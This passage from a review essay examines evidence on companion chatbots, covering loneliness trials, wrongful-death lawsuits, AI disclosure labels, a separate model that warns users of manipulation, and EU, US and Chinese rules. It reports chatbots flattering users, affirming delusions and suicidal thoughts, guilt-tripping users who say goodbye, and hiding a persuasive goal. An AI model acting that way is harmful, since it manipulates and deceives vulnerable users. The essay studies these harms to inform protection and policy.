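Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely in the short term. In experiments separate from their work on farewells, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that daily sessions continued to bring relief over a week. But a week is too short to show whether people start to neglect their friends, and someone who feels better after a session could still be lonelier a year later.

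Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known longer trial, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

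None of the assigned versions had a clear effect on these outcomes. This is the most direct evidence on whether human-like speech causes dependence, and it doesn't support the idea that an expressive voice is enough to cause it. But even the text version wrote fluent, friendly replies, so all the participants used a fairly human-like chatbot. A comparison with a deliberately dull chatbot might have given a different result.

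People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The trial did not randomly assign how much people used it, so something else could explain the link. For example, a man whose marriage breaks down in the second week may feel lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. Heavy use may also have made some people lonelier. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all does harm.

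A chatbot's agreement with its users may matter more than its voice. In the three-week trial with 1,400 Americans, sycophantic AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. A friend who sometimes disagrees may seem less rewarding than a chatbot that never does. The result suggests that the cause is how companies train chatbots, though three weeks is a short time for friendships to weaken.

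Companion apps' manipulative replies to goodbyes are weaker evidence of dependence, since a user can chat for an extra minute without being dependent. The replies do show that some apps discourage people from leaving, which is a concern when someone already uses the app too much.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Since 2024, families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives, many of them by suicide. The complaints describe real conversations but give only one side's account, and their claims about what caused the deaths are allegations. These are some of the main suits.

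| Suit | What the plaintiffs blame | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A companion chatbot that encouraged emotional dependence in a 14-year-old | Settlement and dismissal, January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Replies that validated a 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts and gave him dangerous information | Coordinated with similar suits in San Francisco |
| Two suits over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son | Replies that confirmed the son's delusions about his mother | State suit coordinated with the others, federal suit continuing |
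| Suit over the death of a woman with epilepsy | A schedule for reducing her medication | Filed October 2026 |
| Eight American states v. OpenAI | False claims of safety, along with sycophancy and imitated emotion | Filed October 2026 |

Megan Garcia brought the first of these lawsuits after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died. In May 2025 the judge treated the chatbot as a product and not as speech, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). The ruling matters for claims about design because product liability depends on whether a product was defective. But it came before anyone had to prove that a defect caused the death.

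The case never reached that stage. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed it in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* reports that the two companies also agreed to settle similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, in which parents claimed that companion chatbots had encouraged emotional dependence, self-harm or violent thoughts. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so the settlement is weak evidence about whether the chatbot's design caused the harm.

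Most of the remaining suits are against OpenAI. In February 2026, a judge in San Francisco coordinated twelve of them and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Despite that title, some of the plaintiffs are users who survived. The allegations include reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The suits concern GPT-4o, the model whose sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Tech Justice Law, a group that brings such suits, says in its *Case Update* that the plaintiffs consider the model a defective product.

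OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, it said that ChatGPT had urged their son to seek help more than a hundred times and that he had misused the product. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

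The suits over the Adams deaths concern a man who killed his mother and then himself. They allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a court has refused to halt the federal suit.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen more suits in two days of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. They might win on that point without proving that a particular design feature caused a particular death.

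### What caused the deaths?

The plaintiffs blame several things. The epilepsy case is mostly about the content of ChatGPT's advice. The woman's parents say ChatGPT designed the schedule for coming off her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the schedule was dangerous, it would have been just as dangerous in a curt, machine-like reply, though she might have been less likely to trust it.

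Delusions are a better example of harm through design. A chatbot trained to please its users may agree with a user's delusional fear when a friend would tell him to see a doctor, and if it has memory, it may bring up the fear again in later conversations. OpenAI's withdrawn update and the simulations in which chatbots were trained on user approval both produced this kind of agreement. These results make the plaintiffs' explanation plausible, but they don't establish what happened to any one person.

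Setzer was already struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST, which makes it very hard to tell what would have happened if he had used a different chatbot, or none. His earlier struggles don't clear the company, because a product that many distressed people use needs to be safe for them, and a court can hold a company liable without finding that its product was the only cause.

Counting cases also can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide overall. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among so many people, some would die by suicide after talking to a chatbot even if it had no effect on them. Chatbots may also have persuaded others to seek help, and those people have no reason to sue. To find out, researchers would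 need to follow similar people who use different chatbots or none, and most of the data they would need is available only to the companies.

### Harms without a test

Some of the most serious claims go beyond what the experiments and cases show. The states argue that OpenAI uses sycophancy and imitated emotion to manipulate people, increase engagement and build dependence. The three-week trial gives some support to the claim about sycophancy, but the four-week trial gives none to the claim about emotional voices. Neither trial could show what OpenAI intended.

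The states also allege in their suits that chatbots damage people's critical thinking. Following a chatbot's bad advice in an experiment isn't evidence of that, because someone can trust a chatbot too much on one occasion without becoming worse at reasoning. A test would have to measure how well people reason without the chatbot after months of using it.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns children. The lawsuits are often about teenagers, but the scam study and the four-week trial recruited adults, and the trust experiments used students and adult volunteers. Teenagers may grow attached to a companion chatbot more easily than adults, or tire of it sooner. Researchers can't ethically assign teenagers to a chatbot they expect to harm them, but they could take teenagers who already use a chatbot and assign some of them to a less human-like version of it.

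## Do disclosure, warnings and legal limits protect users?

Lawmakers have acted before researchers have settled which design features cause harm. Companies that offer chatbots in the European Union must make sure users know they are talking to an AI, and New York and California require companion chatbots to repeat this disclosure in some long conversations. Other possible protections include warnings from separate software and limits on how human a chatbot may seem. In experiments on some of these measures, a plain "AI" label has had little effect.

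### Telling people that it is an AI

The case for disclosure is partly moral. Someone who confides in a chatbot, or does it a favour, ought to know that it is not a person. Disclosure might also make people more careful, because they may doubt that a machine understands their situation or feel less obliged to be polite to it.

Knowing that a chatbot is an AI can make people less guarded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model was instructed to argue against people's initial views on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some people believed they were talking to an AI, and others believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

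According to Tomaino, people enjoy changing someone's mind but think an AI's mind can't be changed, so they don't bother to argue with it. In pilot studies, many described the AI's position as hard-coded. Arguing makes people think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it, so someone who doesn't argue is easier to persuade. Tomaino reports later experiments that fit this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when people heard that it was open to persuasion, when they had the goal of persuading it, and when they received a single message they couldn't answer. Huang, Suri and Sénécal (2025), in *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes*, also found that consumers consider AI a poor target for persuasion.

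Tomaino's account includes no figures, so the effect could be small, and few people care deeply about when to exercise. When Boissin and colleagues introduced the same chatbot as either an AI or an expert, the label made no clear difference. The two findings may be compatible, since people might also hesitate to argue with an expert.

Arguing less with a chatbot doesn't always harm the user. Stanford (2025) reports research by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people were more open to opposing political views when they came from an AI. This openness does no harm when the argument is good, but it also makes a chatbot's bad arguments more persuasive.

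Disclosure can have a much larger effect when people are free to end the conversation. In a 2019 field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, Luo and colleagues found that disclosing at the start of a sales call that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers who were told were curter and thought the chatbot knew less. Without the disclosure, many would have thought the caller was a person. They could also hang up, whereas Tomaino's participants had agreed to have a conversation. Disclosure may therefore protect people mainly by helping them decide whether to talk to a chatbot.

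### Telling people what it wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a European-style label in the week before the EU's disclosure rule took effect. In their study, 1,500 British adults each chatted about one of 60 policy issues with a GPT-5.6 model that used the information prompt from the large British study and claimed to speak for a campaign. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the disclosures varied.

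| What people saw | Average shift towards the campaign's position, 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| An "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner during it | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's actual instructions | 6.3 |

The label had practically no effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but they didn't need it, since 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

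Showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect. The instructions revealed the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its orders to hide its goal. People who read them found the conversation more manipulative, reported arguing back more and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. These results fit Tomaino's account, in which arguing back protects people, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about arguing only after measuring opinions, so they can't show that arguing back caused the difference.

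The results also can't show which part of the disclosure worked. A plain warning that the AI would try to persuade made no clear difference in Costello's dialogues about conspiracy theories. Much of the effect here may therefore come from revealing the order to hide the goal, which makes the campaign look dishonest. A campaign that never gave such an order might lose less influence by publishing its instructions.

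A dishonest campaign could publish false disclosures about its chatbot's aim, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audits. They add that people may grow used to them, and that disclosure would disadvantage a government using a chatbot to explain a vaccine as much as it would a propagandist. Knowing a chatbot's aim also doesn't tell users which of its claims are true.

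The philosopher Tarsney has proposed similar but broader disclosure. As Babel and colleagues describe it, companies would disclose the model's version, its prompts and its unedited output. Few users would read all that during a chat, but a journalist or regulator might.

### A dog that barks at manipulation

Companies have little reason to announce that their own chatbot is manipulating someone. *AI Watchdog* tests a program that could warn users independently. It shows an animated dog beside the chat. After each reply, a separate AI model checks for five of DarkBench's six dark patterns (all except user retention). If it detects one, the dog barks, names the suspected pattern and asks a question to make the user reconsider.

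The researchers, most of them at the MIT Media Lab, tested the program on 150 Americans, who used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation about social media. They scripted the chatbot to use ten dark patterns, and participants made a choice after each one. For example, the chatbot claimed to remember the smell of bread, and it called one hotel "a boutique gem" but described a cheaper, better-rated one in a single plain sentence.

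The study had five groups of 30 people. Two groups had a briefing about dark patterns before the chat, and two had the barking dog during it. One group in each pair also had to write something. Everyone could click a flag beside any message they found manipulative.

| Protection | Steered choices on which people followed the chatbot | Dark patterns people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
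| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Barking dog, warning easy to dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Barking dog, written reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot, from about seven in ten choices to just over five in ten. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warning. The researchers had expected the required reply to work best, but it may have annoyed people or distracted them from the choice. The two dog groups didn't clearly differ, though, and the experiment had so few people that it could have missed a real effect of the briefings.

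People rarely noticed manipulation, and noticing it didn't reliably protect them. Four in five flagged nothing. People most often flagged claims to human experience (14%), but they still followed the chatbot in 73% of those cases. *AI Watchdog* also cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them, and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce its influence. In another experiment, people who correctly spotted the steering often chose the promoted product anyway. These findings cast doubt on companies' reliance on labels to keep advertising in chatbots harmless.

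One reason may be that spotting a tactic doesn't show people what to do instead. A tourist who notices that the chatbot is flattering her still doesn't know whether the museum it suggests is any good. She may also follow the suggestion because the museum appeals to her, which isn't a mistake. The experiment's measure of compliance includes some choices like this.

Conversely, the dismissable warning changed people's choices without making them flag more messages. They may have seen no point in flagging a message that the warning had just drawn attention to. But they also didn't report noticing more dark patterns afterwards, so a brief interruption may help people who never consciously conclude that the chatbot is manipulating them.

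Roughly a third of the dog's alerts, about four per person, were also for replies with no scripted manipulation. Some of the benefit could come from making people suspicious of everything the chatbot suggested, including good advice. *AI Watchdog* acknowledges that people also learn to ignore repeated warnings, and its participants had the dog for less than an hour, which may be too short for this to show. Even a new warning can fail. The icon shown with the false health answers had no effect on people's trust in them, and only clicking a verification button helped.

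### Making chatbots less human

Warnings don't change the chatbot, whereas Babel and colleagues' levels would stop most products from claiming to have feelings. This seems feasible, since some models score low on DarkBench. Removing such claims would make chatbots more honest, but there are weaker grounds for expecting it to make them less persuasive, because Kadambi's participants didn't clearly trust a chatbot more when it claimed to share their feelings. Babel and colleagues admit that a robot that keeps denying its agency may make a poor tutor or companion.

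The evidence for plainer voices is weaker, since they didn't clearly reduce dependence in the four-week MIT and OpenAI trial. According to *The User-In-Context Framework*, people in that trial who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or were more drawn to it socially, became more dependent. If so, a company might do more good by noticing which users are struggling than by giving everyone a plainer voice. A single rule for all countries could also work poorly, since people in Brazil and Japan seem to react differently to human-like cues.

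A ban on unprompted messages would be easier to write and to check. The closest test, the experiment with the companion Jessie, supports banning hooks at the end of a chat. It is weaker evidence for banning messages that arrive the next morning, which some lonely users may welcome.

Actually taking a break from AI seems to help. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI for one day or two weeks. The longer break made people less lonely and more sociable. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. A chatbot may therefore reduce human contact without pretending to be a friend, for example when an employee asks it about a spreadsheet instead of asking a colleague. In that case, making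 the chatbot less friendly wouldn't solve the problem.

The experiment paid people $40 a week to stop using AI and included only those willing to accept that amount. The most dependent users might have refused. The experiment also tested two weeks without AI, which is very different from a pop-up that suggests a break and disappears when clicked.

Reminding users that a companion chatbot isn't human may even harm them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these users already know what they are talking to. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more and grow more attached. A reminder could also make an isolated person feel more alone. The paper calls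 for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation. They propose letting users control what a companion remembers and designing healthier ways to stop using the chatbot.

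The way a company introduces such changes matters too. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot. After an update made the chatbot colder and more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved for it, despite knowing it wasn't human. One post can't show how common this is, but a company that suddenly makes a companion less affectionate should expect some users to suffer.

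### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has two rules that bear directly on deceptive chatbots. The first, Article 50, requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI by the start of the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission and national authorities also began enforcing more of the Act, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

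The exception could cover many ordinary chatbots, because almost all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised a chatbot without a label. The rule will probably matter more for phone calls and for accounts that pass as people, where disclosure is also most likely to change what people do.

Article 5 bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only when they aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate provision in the article bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes such harm.

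The companion app that told Martin to buy the yearly plan so he wouldn't face the winter alone was manipulative, but £96 is probably not significant harm. The ban would be more likely to cover an app that used the same tactic to get him to hand over his savings. Someone would still have to show that he would have decided differently without the tactic. That is hard to show for any one person, as it has been in the lawsuits over deaths, and experiments can measure only the average effect across a group.

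The ban dates from February 2025, and its enforcement was part of the August 2026 expansion (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Companies with the most advanced models must also address the risk of harmful manipulation. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code for meeting the transparency rules.

### America and China

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this need not happen more than once a day, and again at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

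California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires such a procedure. It requires a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's warning applies most directly to these reminders, because companion users are the most likely to find them painful. People injured by a violation of the law can sue.

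China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft barred emotional manipulation, required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and required companion services to let people leave easily. The last requirement targets the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found, which the American reminders don't address.

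The US Federal Trade Commission relies on a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The orders didn't require the companies to change their products.

| Rule | Human-like speech | Topic suggestion | Adaptive learning | Cross-cultural naturalness |
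|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU disclosure rule | Requires a notice, allows any style | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU manipulation ban | Only in cases of significant harm | Only in cases of significant harm | Only in cases of significant harm | Only in cases of significant harm |
| New York | Requires repeated notices | Not limited | Not limited | Not covered |
| California | Requires a notice in some cases | Not limited, but minors get break reminders | Not limited | Not covered |
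| China's 2025 draft | Barred emotional manipulation | Barred obstacles to leaving | Required consent before training on users' chats | Not covered |
| US law on unfair or deceptive practices | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case |

New York's law defines an AI companion partly by its memory of earlier conversations and its unprompted questions about feelings, but limits neither. No rule in the table specifically restricts fluent, native-sounding speech, and such a restriction would mostly hurt people who want help in their own language.

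Among European rules, the regulation on political advertising most resembles the disclosure that worked in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. It requires advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how. The regulation does not govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a model. A campaign's chatbot would have to reveal whom it works for and what it is meant to make people believe. Extending the idea to shopping assistants would be harder, because a company can train a chatbot on sales without writing an instruction to sell.
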